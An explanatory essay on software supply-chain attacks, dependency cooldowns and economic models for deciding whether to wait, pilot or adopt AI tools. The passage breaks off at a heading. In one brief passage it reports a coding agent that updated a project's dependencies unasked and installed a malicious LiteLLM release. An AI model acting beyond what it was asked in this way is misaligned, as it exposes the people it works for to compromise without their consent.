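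A release can spread without anyone deciding to install it. Developers often accept a range of versions, so the next installation picks up the newest one in that range. Update tools such as GitHub's Dependabot also look for new releases and propose installing them. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 56% of Dependabot's update schedules were daily and other software automatically accepted 8% of its proposals. The monitoring company Datadog reports in *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) that half of the organizations it examined used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

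In September 2025, an attacker tricked a maintainer into giving away login details, then published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages. Together, these packages are downloaded more than 2 billion times a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that the malicious versions were live for roughly two hours before npm removed them. If downloads were spread evenly over the week, about 24 million would have happened in that time, although many would have been of older, safe versions.

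### The evidence for a short wait

A *cooldown* is a fixed wait between a software release and its installation. William Woodruff recommended the practice in November 2025 after reviewing ten supply-chain attacks. Eight of them were stopped in less than a week, so a seven-day cooldown would have blocked the bad release. A fourteen-day cooldown would have blocked only one more attack, while delaying every ordinary improvement by another seven days.

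Attacks since then have been just as short. In March 2026, people discovered malicious versions of Axios, an npm package with over 100 million weekly downloads, about three hours after their release. That month, attackers also published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI models. These were live for about 40 minutes but affected more than 2,500 organizations, according to Secureframe, a company that sells compliance software.

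In July, GitHub made a three-day wait, or "cooldown", the default for Dependabot. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that security updates still arrive at once. The default could make a large difference because few projects had chosen to wait. By the end of April, only 135 of the 1,462 popular projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied had set a cooldown in Dependabot.

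A cooldown can also fail without anyone noticing. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a contributor to the Nx software project who installed a malicious package 77 minutes after its release. The project had a seven-day cooldown in its settings, but its installation tool was too old to recognize the setting and ignored it. The credentials stolen in that attack contributed to a malicious release of one of Nx's own products a week later. An organization should test that its cooldown blocks a new release.

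These examples probably make cooldowns look more effective than they are, because they mostly involve popular packages, where many people could notice a problem. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that malicious packages had been available for an average of 209 days (median 67) before anyone publicly reported them. Detection has probably improved since then, but some attacks still last for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole Amazon cloud credentials from March 2021 until November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads, or about 28 a day. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023. Waiting a week would have protected very few of the people who downloaded these packages.

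Attackers could also adapt. insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, quotes Woodruff's figures but objects that they come from a time when attackers expected people to update quickly. If everyone waited a week, an attacker could write code that does nothing for two weeks. Datadog expects some attackers to do this. Cooldowns would still give people time to inspect the code before it ran, but they would probably stop fewer attacks than they would have in the past.

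Registries can close some of the loopholes in cooldowns. An attacker might add a malicious file to a release that is already old enough to pass a cooldown. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days, although nobody has confirmed such an attack there.

### The attack on XZ Utils

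Many Linux systems include XZ Utils, which is compression software. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces an attack on the software that took more than two years to prepare.

Someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless change in October 2021 and kept contributing useful work. In 2022, several people complained that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and pressed him to share control. Their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented these people. Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and published a first official release in March 2023. On February 24, 2024, Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that would let the attacker run commands on certain Linux machines without logging in.

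Andres Freund, a software developer, disclosed the backdoor on March 29, which was 34 days after that release. He had noticed that failed remote logins were using a surprising amount of computing power. According to Maric, a delay of about half a second led him to the backdoor, and no routine security check was involved.

A cooldown of seven or fourteen days would not have kept this version out. A forty-day cooldown would have, but only because someone already using the version happened to investigate a small delay. Tan's 28 months of good work also gave other developers no warning, because the attack had not yet begun.

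### Flaws that stay hidden for years

Most security flaws are accidents, and they usually last much longer than attacks. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, studied 5,914 flaws in 11 open-source projects. An average of 1,501 days passed between the change that introduced a flaw and the change that fixed it, and the median was 1,078 days. Project averages ranged from about two years for the Chromium browser to almost nine for the network tool Tcpdump.

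The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so the share of flaws that developers fix within *w* days is about 1 − e^(−*w*/1501):

| Time since the flaw entered the code | Share fixed |
| --- | --- |
| 3 days | 0.2% |
| 7 days | 0.5% |
| 14 days | 0.9% |
| 1 year | 22% |
| 5 years | 70% |

Under this distribution, a flaw that has survived for a year is no more likely to be fixed in the next year than a new flaw. The table is also too optimistic, because it covers only flaws that somebody eventually found.

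*Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) examined 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years, but 13.5% lasted more than five years. Many of the bugs were ordinary errors rather than security flaws, which may partly explain why they were found sooner than the vulnerabilities above.

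Bugs from recent years appear to be found much faster partly because the data leave out those not yet found. Bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, compared with 0.8 years for those introduced in 2022. But Qu collected the data in January 2026, too early to include any 2022 bug that takes ten years to find. Statisticians call this *right-censoring*.

Suppose that developers introduce 100 bugs every year, find 50 of them after six months and the other 50 after ten years. A researcher in 2026 would calculate an average discovery time of 5.25 years for bugs introduced in 2010. For 2022, the researcher would know about only the 50 bugs found after six months and calculate an average of six months, even though developers were finding bugs no faster.

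Qu prefers to compare the share of bugs found within a year, which rose from 0% for 2010 to 69% for 2022. This has the same problem, because the share is calculated only from bugs that someone has found. In the example above, the share would rise from 50% to 100%. The 0% is also hard to believe, because Qu could trace a bug only if its fix named the change that caused it, and developers probably named it less often in 2010. Better testing tools may well have sped up discovery, but these figures can't show by how much.

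Grouping flaws by the year they were fixed can mislead in the opposite direction. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of vulnerabilities when they were fixed rose by about 43 days per year. Some of that rise is unavoidable, since a five-year-old project cannot contain a ten-year-old flaw.

The known harms of an AI tool can give a similarly false impression. If a tool has been available for one year, every known harm took less than a year to find.

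### When a wait helps

Waiting to adopt a tool protects an organization only from harms that others discover and report during the wait. A city that waited two weeks before copying the housing office would not have learned about the wrong refusals, which took sixteen months to discover.

Scanners can shorten the wait by finding malicious code before it harms anyone. So it makes sense to wait a few days before adopting a popular package, even though a wait that short reveals almost nothing about ordinary flaws in its code.

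### If everyone waits, who finds the problem?

Paterson (2026) argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns, which delay installing new software releases, work by letting other people be harmed first. People without a cooldown become unpaid testers, and everyone else benefits when they get hacked. If everyone adopted the same one-week cooldown, there would be no early victims to warn the rest, and the attack would begin a week later.

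Where people live can also affect who installs a release first. The malicious Axios versions were live from 00:21 to 03:15 UTC, when it was morning in Tokyo and Sydney. Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* proposes giving each project a different wait, calculated as 14 days × √*h*, where *h* is effectively a random number between 0 and 1. This formula favours later adoption, although the proposal describes it as favouring early adoption. Only 0.5% of projects would install a release within a day, and 25% within a week. About one project in 13,000 would have installed the malicious Axios versions before their removal. Varying the wait would spread the risk more fairly, though some projects would still have to install each release first.

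Paterson would rather have the registry hold every new release in an *upload queue* before making it available. During the wait, scanners could examine the release, volunteers could test it, and the registry could notify all the package's maintainers. A maintainer whose account had been stolen might then learn of the release in time to stop it. The queue would also protect people who had never heard of cooldowns or had set them up incorrectly.

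The Debian Linux project already makes new packages wait, which gives people time to find problems but doesn't guarantee that they will. Packages enter a version called "unstable" and usually stay there 2 to 10 days before moving to "testing". The XZ Utils backdoor went unnoticed and moved to "testing" after six days, but Andres Freund found it before it reached Debian's much slower "stable" version.

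In May 2026, npm introduced an optional queue in which a maintainer must approve each release with a second proof of identity, as GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes. This should make stolen publishing credentials less useful. But the queue doesn't require a minimum wait or an outside review, so it would not have stopped Tan, who was a maintainer.

The best reply to the free-rider objection is that people can find many bad releases by scanning them, so someone who waits need not rely on another user being harmed first. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested an automated scanner on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. The scanner found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised two false alarms a day for people to check. The project reported 346 malicious packages in all.

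That reply works better for obvious malicious code than for code as carefully hidden as the XZ Utils backdoor. It also doesn't settle who pays for the scanning. Paterson suggests charging companies that want a faster review, while Nesbitt would like a shared, funded service to review urgent fixes.

### What waiting costs

Waiting to install updates delays security fixes as well as any attacks hidden in the updates. Once developers publish a security fix, an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated. Attackers can now use AI to find flaws much faster than people did during the years covered by the lifetime studies, so a week's delay in installing a security fix is more dangerous than it used to be.

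AI can also help defenders find problems before release. Qu trained a model that, in a test on kernel code from 2024, flagged 92% of changes that introduced bugs and wrongly flagged 1.2% of safe changes. If such tools also become good at catching malicious releases, a shorter cooldown could provide the same protection.

Letting security updates skip the cooldown removes much of the downside of waiting, but only if someone has labelled them correctly. A developer may fix a dangerous flaw without realizing it, and the update will then wait with the others. As insanitybit points out, an attacker who controls a package could also abuse the exception by announcing a flaw in the old version so that users rush to install the malicious new one. Urgent updates therefore need a quick review of their own.

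An organization should also avoid letting a short wait become a habit of not updating. *Dependency Practices for Vulnerability Mitigation* (2023) found that packages that accept new versions freely tend to expose their users to known flaws for less time. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) simulated npm projects pinning their direct dependencies to exact versions and found that this left them with more outdated and vulnerable code. In projects with many dependencies, pinning even increased exposure to malicious updates, because of how npm chooses versions for indirect dependencies.

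### Waiting for a new AI tool

Earlier users of an AI tool can reveal some of its harms quickly:

| Possible harm | How people would discover it | Would a two-week wait help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new model fails at common tasks | Ordinary use | Usually |
| A popular add-on contains malicious code | Scanners, or users whose systems behave oddly | Usually |
| A new model screens job applicants more harshly | Running the same applications through both versions | Only if someone tests a similar use |
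| AI-written payroll code fails at the end of the tax year | The end of the tax year, or a careful review | Rarely |
| AI-written code becomes hard to maintain | Months of further changes | No |
| Staff lose a skill | Testing them without the tool | No |
| The vendor raises its price once customers depend on it | Contract renewal | No |

A short wait before switching to a new model usually has little downside, as long as the vendor still offers the old one. An organization should use the time to run its own test cases, because other people's experience may not apply. A malicious package usually contains the same code wherever people install it, but a model that works well for programmers could make serious mistakes in a law firm's contracts.

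AI tools also have dependencies. Paterson points out that the instruction files people download for AI agents can change what an agent does, much as a software package can. An agent may also install software without being asked. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes a coding agent that updated a project's dependencies on its own and installed the malicious version of LiteLLM. The company discovered the infection only because of unusual load on the system. A cooldown therefore has to cover agents as well as people.

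Even a long wait may reveal little about slower harms. A hospital that held off when the Polish endoscopy centres introduced their AI tool would have waited more than three years for their results on doctors' skills. The Norwegian study would then have reopened the question.

The free-rider problem is also worse for these harms. Independent testers, like scanners for software packages, may find dangerous answers or security flaws before most people start using a model. But they can't tell by inspecting a model whether doctors who use it for two years will lose a skill. To find out, some doctors have to use it and someone has to measure what happens. A hospital that waits can still help by recording how well its doctors work without AI and sharing the results, which would give earlier adopters a comparison group.

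## Is it better to wait, to run a pilot or to adopt at once?

The choice depends mainly on how hard the tool would be to give up and where evidence of harm would come from. Waiting makes most sense when the tool would be hard to give up and other people's experience will reveal the harm in the meantime. If nobody can learn about the harm without using the tool, a pilot or even full adoption may be better. But a pilot is much less useful if it ends before the harm appears.

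### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a hospital can spend 100 on rebuilding its appointment system around an AI tool. The tool is equally likely to bring benefits worth 180 or 60 over its life. Either way, 15 of that comes in the first year. Adopting now brings an average net gain of 120 − 100 = 20.

In a year, however, results from other hospitals will show which kind of tool it is. If the hospital waits, it gives up the first year's benefit of 15 but can refuse a bad tool. It then has an even chance of gaining 65 or nothing, an average of 32.5. Waiting is better, although adopting now would also bring a gain on average.

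Waiting loses this advantage if the hospital can easily get its money back. With a full refund after the first year, adopting now would gain either 80 or 15, an average of 47.5. Even a refund of 70 would make adopting now as good as waiting. Before deciding to wait a year, an organization should find out what it would cost to make the tool easier to stop using.

The extra value of being able to decide later is called *option value*. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that develops a wilderness cannot restore it after learning how valuable it was, so it should generally develop less than a simple comparison of average costs and benefits suggests. This holds even if the government does not mind risk, and the hospital above also compared only averages.

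*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) made a similar argument about companies, which usually cannot recover what they invest but can often postpone investing it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) notes that Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book also found a positive option value under uncertainty and irreversibility. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adds the condition that there must be an opportunity to learn more.

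### Waiting while the evidence improves

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to AI across a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, but nobody knows whether or when this will happen. If it does, some of the sectors using the new technology will be unable to switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to remove AI chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm students.

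Suppose the new technology suits every sector equally well. Before any disaster, society should let a sector switch if

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

*N* is the sector's yearly output with the new technology and *O* its output with the old one, so the left side is the extra output from switching. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck:

- *μ* is the probability that a disaster will ever happen, given that none has happened yet.
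- *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is going to be one.
- *η* is the probability that the sector cannot switch back.
- *O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) is the present value of the old output that a stuck sector gives up, where *ρ* is the discount rate and *g*ₒ is the old technology's growth rate.
- (*D* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ) is the present value of the damage beyond what the new technology produces. *D* is the yearly damage as a multiple of its output, and *g*ₙ is its growth rate.

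Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, while improvements to the new technology raise *N*. Society should therefore start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add others later. In the main example, *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 5% a year, *η* is one half, and the damage ranges from one to five times output. Every sector should use the new technology after about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and after almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

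In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume that more capable AI also does more damage when it goes wrong. With a discount rate of 4%, 1/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ) is about 71 at the lower growth rate and 500 at the higher one, so being stuck with the technology is as bad as 71 or 500 years of damage at today's level. Faster growth also places more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. By the formula, a sector with damage of twice its output should switch after about 29 years at the lower growth rate and 37 at the higher one.

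The result reverses when the damage is smaller than the new technology's output. Society should then adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

Few organizations should count 500 years of damage when they choose software, so the same reasoning is more useful over a shorter period. Suppose a tool gains a company 10 a year and has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, the harm arrives at a rate of 25% a year. Once the harm arrives, there is a 50% chance that the company can't stop using the tool, in which case it loses 30 a year.

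If it would be stuck for four years, the total loss is 120, and the expected loss from each year of use is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 120 = 3. The company should adopt now, because it gains 10. If it would be stuck for twenty years, the expected loss is 15 and it should wait. After two quiet years, the probability that the tool is harmful falls to about 13%. The expected loss is then just under 10, so the company should adopt. (These figures ignore discounting.)

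As with software updates, waiting protects the company only if others would reveal the harm in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman make a stronger assumption, that evidence arrives at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. They think this is reasonable for many misuses, because people can recognize them before use is widespread. They leave learning through use to later research.

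### When people can learn only by using the tool

Gans (2024) challenges that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Gans calls learning without adoption "lab learning" and argues that it works poorly when a harm depends on how people respond to AI. For example, a lab study may not show how a chatbot changes students' motivation over several years.

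In Gans's model, a planner chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit *b* in each period, but there is a probability *μ* that it also does damage *d*. The planner multiplies second-period results by a discount factor *δ*. Suppose *b* is 1, *d* is 4 and *δ* is 0.9. Without learning, full use yields an average net benefit of 1 − 4*μ* per period, so the planner should adopt only if *μ* is below 0.25.

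Now suppose a period of full use reveals the harm for certain, and the planner can stop using AI at no cost. Adopting at once is worth

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*.

The planner risks the damage in the first period but continues only if AI turns out to be safe. The total is positive when

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*) = 1.9/4.9 = 0.39.

At a probability of 0.3, for example, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second. Adopting is worth 0.43 overall, even though the first period alone is a bad bet. (The January 2024 draft prints this threshold with *d* − *δb* in the denominator, which would raise it to 0.61. The draft's own payoffs contradict that figure, because adopting at a probability of 0.5 loses 0.55 on average.)

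If the planner can never reduce use, early adoption is much less attractive. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of full use in the first period. With the same payoffs, the planner should adopt fully at once only if *μ* is below about 0.15. At 0.25, it should adopt halfway and expand if no harm appears. Above about 0.29, it should not adopt at all. The draft puts this limit at 0.33, but at that value even the best partial adoption loses on average.

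In the published version, Gans (2025) also concludes that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's own summary, concludes that the case for a pause depends on being able to learn about the harms during it. This is a fair objection to an organization that keeps postponing a decision without saying what new evidence it expects.

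### When the harm shows too late

Gans assumes that full use reveals any harm by the end of the first period. The housing office in the earlier example needed sixteen months to discover its harm, so it would have missed the harm if the first period had been a year. The following extension, which is not in Gans's paper, allows for harm that is discovered after the first period.

Let *f* be the probability that a real harm shows itself in time for the second decision. Otherwise, the planner continues to use the tool and suffers the damage again. Adopting at once is then worth

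(1 + *δ*)(*b* − *μd*) + *δμf*(*d* − *b*).

The part with *f* is the value of being able to stop. The planner discovers a harm with probability *μf*, and stopping then saves *d* − *b*. Adoption is worthwhile when

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / [(1 + *δ*)*d* − *δf*(*d* − *b*)].

If *f* is 1, the threshold is 0.39, as before. If *f* is 0.2, it is 1.9/7.06, or 0.27, which is barely above the 0.25 without learning. The delay therefore removes most of the reason to adopt in order to learn.

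A pilot can reduce the cost of learning. Suppose it covers only a tenth of the work but is just as likely as full use to reveal the harm. The first-period gain or loss is then a tenth as large, and everything else stays the same:

| Probability that harm shows in time (*f*) | Adopting at once is worthwhile below | A 10% pilot is worthwhile below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
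| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the harm shows in time, a small pilot can be worth running even if the tool is probably harmful. At a probability of 0.5, full adoption loses 0.55 on average, while the pilot gains 0.35. When *f* is 0.2, the pilot adds very little, and at a probability of 0.3, for instance, the organization would do better not to start.

The extension assumes that using the tool in the first period causes harm whether or not anyone notices. That fits wrong refusals that nobody has traced to the tool, and roughly fits AI-written code whose repair costs come later. It does not fit a harm, such as a price increase, that begins only in the second period and depends on use in that period, because the organization can stop using the tool before then.

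A pilot may also be too small. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that can release an AI system to a limited group before deciding on a full release. The chance of learning something useful rises with the number of users and reaches certainty at *κ* users. With fewer users, it is (users/*κ*)^*α*, where *α* is less than 1. If *κ* is 1,000 and *α* is 0.5, a test with 250 users has a 50% chance of being informative. The first few users add the most to this chance, which favours a limited test. The paper's real example is Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

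However, Guerreiro and colleagues treat the short-run effect as the long-run effect plus a random error that averages zero. In their model, early tests neither exaggerate nor understate the harm on average, but a test that ends before a delayed harm appears will always understate it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models people as learning about a technology both by using it more widely and by letting time pass. A side effect may become visible only after enough time, so a large short trial and a small long one may together reveal less than a large long one. For example, a thousand people using a tool for a month could reveal its common errors, and ten people using it for two years could show whether users lose a skill. Neither group would reveal a problem that affects one person in 200 after a year.

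### When a pilot beats both alternatives

A pilot can also be worthwhile because the organization learns how to use AI well. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a single firm that can adopt now, run a pilot or wait while AI improves. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, a venture capital firm.

The firm's gain from using AI in one period is its own capability multiplied by the quality of the AI. In the main example, its capability is 0.8, the AI's quality is 1, and full adoption costs 2. Next period's quality is uncertain. The firm has these options:

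- If it waits, it can adopt next period, but that pays only if quality exceeds 2.5, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.
- If it runs a pilot, it pays 0.12 and its capability rises to 1.2. Adopting next period then pays once quality exceeds 1.67.
- If it adopts now, it gains 0.8 at once and its capability rises to 1.0. But its system captures only part of any later improvement in AI, because the firm has built its work around today's version.

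Tewari multiplies next period's results by 0.95 and calculates the average value of each option:

| Expected quality next period | Share of improvement an early system captures | Adopt now | Pilot | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

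The pilot is better than waiting when it costs less than it adds to the expected value of the later decision. With an expected quality of 1.8, the firm could pay up to 0.22 for it. The pilot must also be better than adopting now, which depends on how easily the firm could upgrade an early system. At an expected quality of 1.8, adopting now is best if the early system captures at least 48% of the improvement. At 2.4, it must capture at least 73%, so faster progress can be a reason to experiment more and commit later.

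Greater uncertainty about progress has a similar effect. If very good and very bad outcomes become more likely but the average stays the same, the value of adopting now does not change. But waiting and piloting become more valuable, because the firm can still decline to adopt if the AI turns out badly.

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real firms. Tewari also assumes that the firm knows in advance how much the pilot will teach it, and that making a system easy to upgrade costs nothing. A real pilot might teach staff the quirks of a model that the vendor retires a year later. Knowing how to check an AI's work, or which cases need a person's judgement, is more likely to remain useful.

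This model assumes that AI does no harm, which is its biggest omission for an organization worried about late harm. The most the firm can lose on a pilot is the 0.12 it pays. But in the earlier example of deferred repair bills, the three-month pilot looked like a gain of 30 and ended as a loss of 15. In the second row of the table above, the pilot beats waiting by only 0.10, so a larger expected loss from late harm would make waiting the better choice.

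### What is best for everyone may not be best for one organization

Most of these models describe what a whole society or its regulator should do. Dixit and Pindyck's theory and Tewari's model are about a single firm:

| Model | Who decides | How evidence arrives | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Society, with a second version for private firms | With time, however few people use AI | Adopt gradually if the harm is large and hard to undo |
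| Gans | Society | Through use | Adopt sooner if use is easy to reverse |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A regulator overseeing a developer | Through a limited test | When the risk is uncertain enough, test before full release |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | A regulator overseeing a firm | Through use and with time | Limit how fast use can grow |
| Tewari | One firm | AI's progress becomes clear with time, and a pilot builds skill | Run a pilot if it teaches enough for its cost |

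The difference matters because one organization can learn from another. Suppose 20 hospitals each face Gans's payoffs, with a 0.3 probability of harm and a first period that reveals it for certain. A hospital expects to gain 0.43 if it adopts now and 0.63 if it waits for another hospital to adopt and report the result. Another hospital's experience works much like lab learning, but one hospital has to adopt before the others can learn from it, which creates the same free-rider problem as with software updates.

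If the probability of harm is 0.5, no hospital would go first without compensation, because it would expect to lose 0.55. Yet the other 19 would gain 0.45 each from its experience, or 8.55 in all, and could cover its expected loss by paying about 0.03 each. This is a strong argument for hospitals to fund a shared pilot, but it depends on seeing the harm in time. If *f* is only 0.2, a first period with no visible harm lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.44. The others still should not adopt, so they would gain nothing from the risk the first hospital took.

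Acemoglu and Lensman's model also shows roughly how much too early a firm might adopt when others bear part of the harm. In one example, firms count only the square root of the true damage, so they treat damage of four times output as twice output. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, such a firm would adopt after about 29 years, while the best time for society would be after about 40.

Koh and Sanguanmoo study how a regulator could restrain a firm like this without knowing everything the firm knows. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how widely the firm can use the technology at each point in time and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator doesn't need to penalize the firm for staying below the cap. In their model, the firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble, so if it chooses to go slower, its caution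 also benefits society.

Managers of a large organization may be in a similar position when an eager department knows a tool better than they do. They could cap the department's use for the next six months and let it expand more slowly than the cap allows if it wishes. The proof would not apply if the department were holding back only to avoid the effort of learning something new.

### When the costs come first

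Some good tools look bad in a short trial. Suppose a tool loses 10 units a month for the first year, while staff learn to use it and the organization restructures its data, and gains 15 a month afterwards. A three-month pilot would show a loss of 30 units. The running total falls to −120 by month 12, returns to zero at the end of month 20 and reaches +240 by month 36. Economists call this pattern a *productivity J-curve* because the line dips before it rises.

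The best evidence on AI comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined two Census Bureau surveys, covering 2017 and 2021, with performance records for tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. Greater use of AI was associated with lower productivity at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in the paper's measure of AI use was associated with 1.33% less output from the same labour, equipment and materials.

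McElheran and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of AI from other differences between businesses. They estimated a loss of roughly 44%, but only for businesses that were close to the line between adopting AI and not adopting it. They do not think businesses that were already well prepared for AI would lose nearly as much.

Factories that used more AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs in the short run. This suggests that they were disrupting real work, not just spending money on training and software that weren't counted as investment in the productivity figures.

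Over the following years, early adopters that survived grew faster than others. Among younger factories, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, greater use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years, while employment across the sector fell by 1.5%.

An organization should not assume that its own losses will turn into gains. The comparison leaves out businesses that closed, which may include those that AI hurt most. The researchers did not know exactly when each business adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they could not identify when the average adopter began to benefit. The AI systems they studied were also industrial ones from before the spread of generative AI. An office assistant that needs no new machinery could cause much smaller early losses.

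*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found signs of a similar J-curve in profit margins at large American companies outside the technology sector. Technology firms showed no clear dip, and those using AI most had margins about 5 percentage points higher than those using it least. The sectors may differ because technology firms already had much of the data and software they needed. But outside the technology sector, the firms that expected most from AI may also have adopted it most heavily, which would make its later benefits look larger than they are.

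A manager with a disappointing pilot therefore needs to know what caused the loss. Moving records into a new system is a one-time cost. But if staff spend an hour a day correcting the AI's mistakes, the loss will continue unless the tool improves or they learn to use it better. The manager could list these costs separately in the pilot's accounts and predict when each should fall. If correction time has not fallen by the predicted month, the J-curve is no longer a good explanation for the loss.

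Some early losses may be the start of a lasting harm. McElheran and colleagues found that abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as structured production monitoring, could explain about half of the productivity loss at older factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* had put the share at about a third in its April 2025 version. Such a factory would not recover just by waiting for its staff to get used to the AI, and would probably have to bring the old practices back.

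## How can a rollout be set up so that late harm shows early and can be undone?

An organization can give the tool to a few randomly chosen teams well before the rest, regularly test how well people work without it, and pay to keep another way of doing the work. If the tool causes harm slowly, the first teams will suffer it while most of their colleagues still have time to stop using the tool. But the organization has to measure the right thing, and the figures that are easiest to collect early often predict later outcomes poorly.

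### Choosing an early indicator

An early indicator is valid only if the tool affects the late outcome through that indicator. The heart drugs in the CAST trial did not meet this condition. If managers told the housing office's caseworkers to open every file, for example, some would click on each file but still read only the summary. The wrong refusals would then continue even though the number of opened files had recovered.

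A single early result rarely captures everything that matters, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several in *The Surrogate Index*. They use older records, which contain both early results and final outcomes, to work out a formula that predicts the final outcome from the early results. They then apply the formula to everyone in an experiment where only the early results are known, and compare the average prediction for people with and without the treatment.

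Suppose an insurer wants to predict how an AI tool will affect the number of disputes it loses over two years. In its old records, handlers whose share of files read in full was 10 percentage points lower lost 0.5 more disputes per 100 claims. Each extra percentage point of audit errors was associated with another 0.3 lost disputes per 100 claims. In a three-month experiment, the tool lowers the share of files read in full by 20 points and raises audit errors by 2 points. The index predicts 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 more lost disputes per 100 claims.

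This prediction is right only under three assumptions:

- **Fair comparison:** people with and without the tool are otherwise alike, which random assignment should achieve.
- **Surrogacy:** once the early results are known, having the tool makes no further difference to the outcome.
- **Comparability:** early results predict the outcome in the same way in the old records and in the experiment.

Nobody can check these assumptions from the two data sets alone, because neither records both who had the tool and the final outcomes.

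Athey and colleagues could check predictions of long-term results in one case, a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In a randomized trial of 5,445 people in Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set those results aside and tried to predict them using records from 13,725 people in three other places.

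| Early results used | Average effect so far, projected forward | Surrogate index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so projecting the first 18 months forward would have given an estimate almost twice the true effect. The index was far too low after three months but nearly right after 18. An index succeeded sooner in business, where *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared one with actual revenue over 18 months and found that the two gave indistinguishable estimates after the first month.

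A new kind of tool can break the comparability assumption. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising, where clicks on informative advertisements predict sales because people who click often go on to buy the product. Clickbait attracts clicks from people who don't want the product, so the old relationship between clicks and sales no longer holds. AI could cause the same problem with written work. A clear, well-organized report used to be a fairly good sign that its author had understood the case, but an AI tool can write one for someone who has not read the file.

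The insurer's index could also exaggerate the harm. Handlers who skipped files in the past may have been rushed or careless, while those who skip them now have a summary that may be good enough. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden differences like this can cause the *surrogate paradox*, in which a change looks good in early results but is harmful in the long run.

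### What online companies have learned from long experiments

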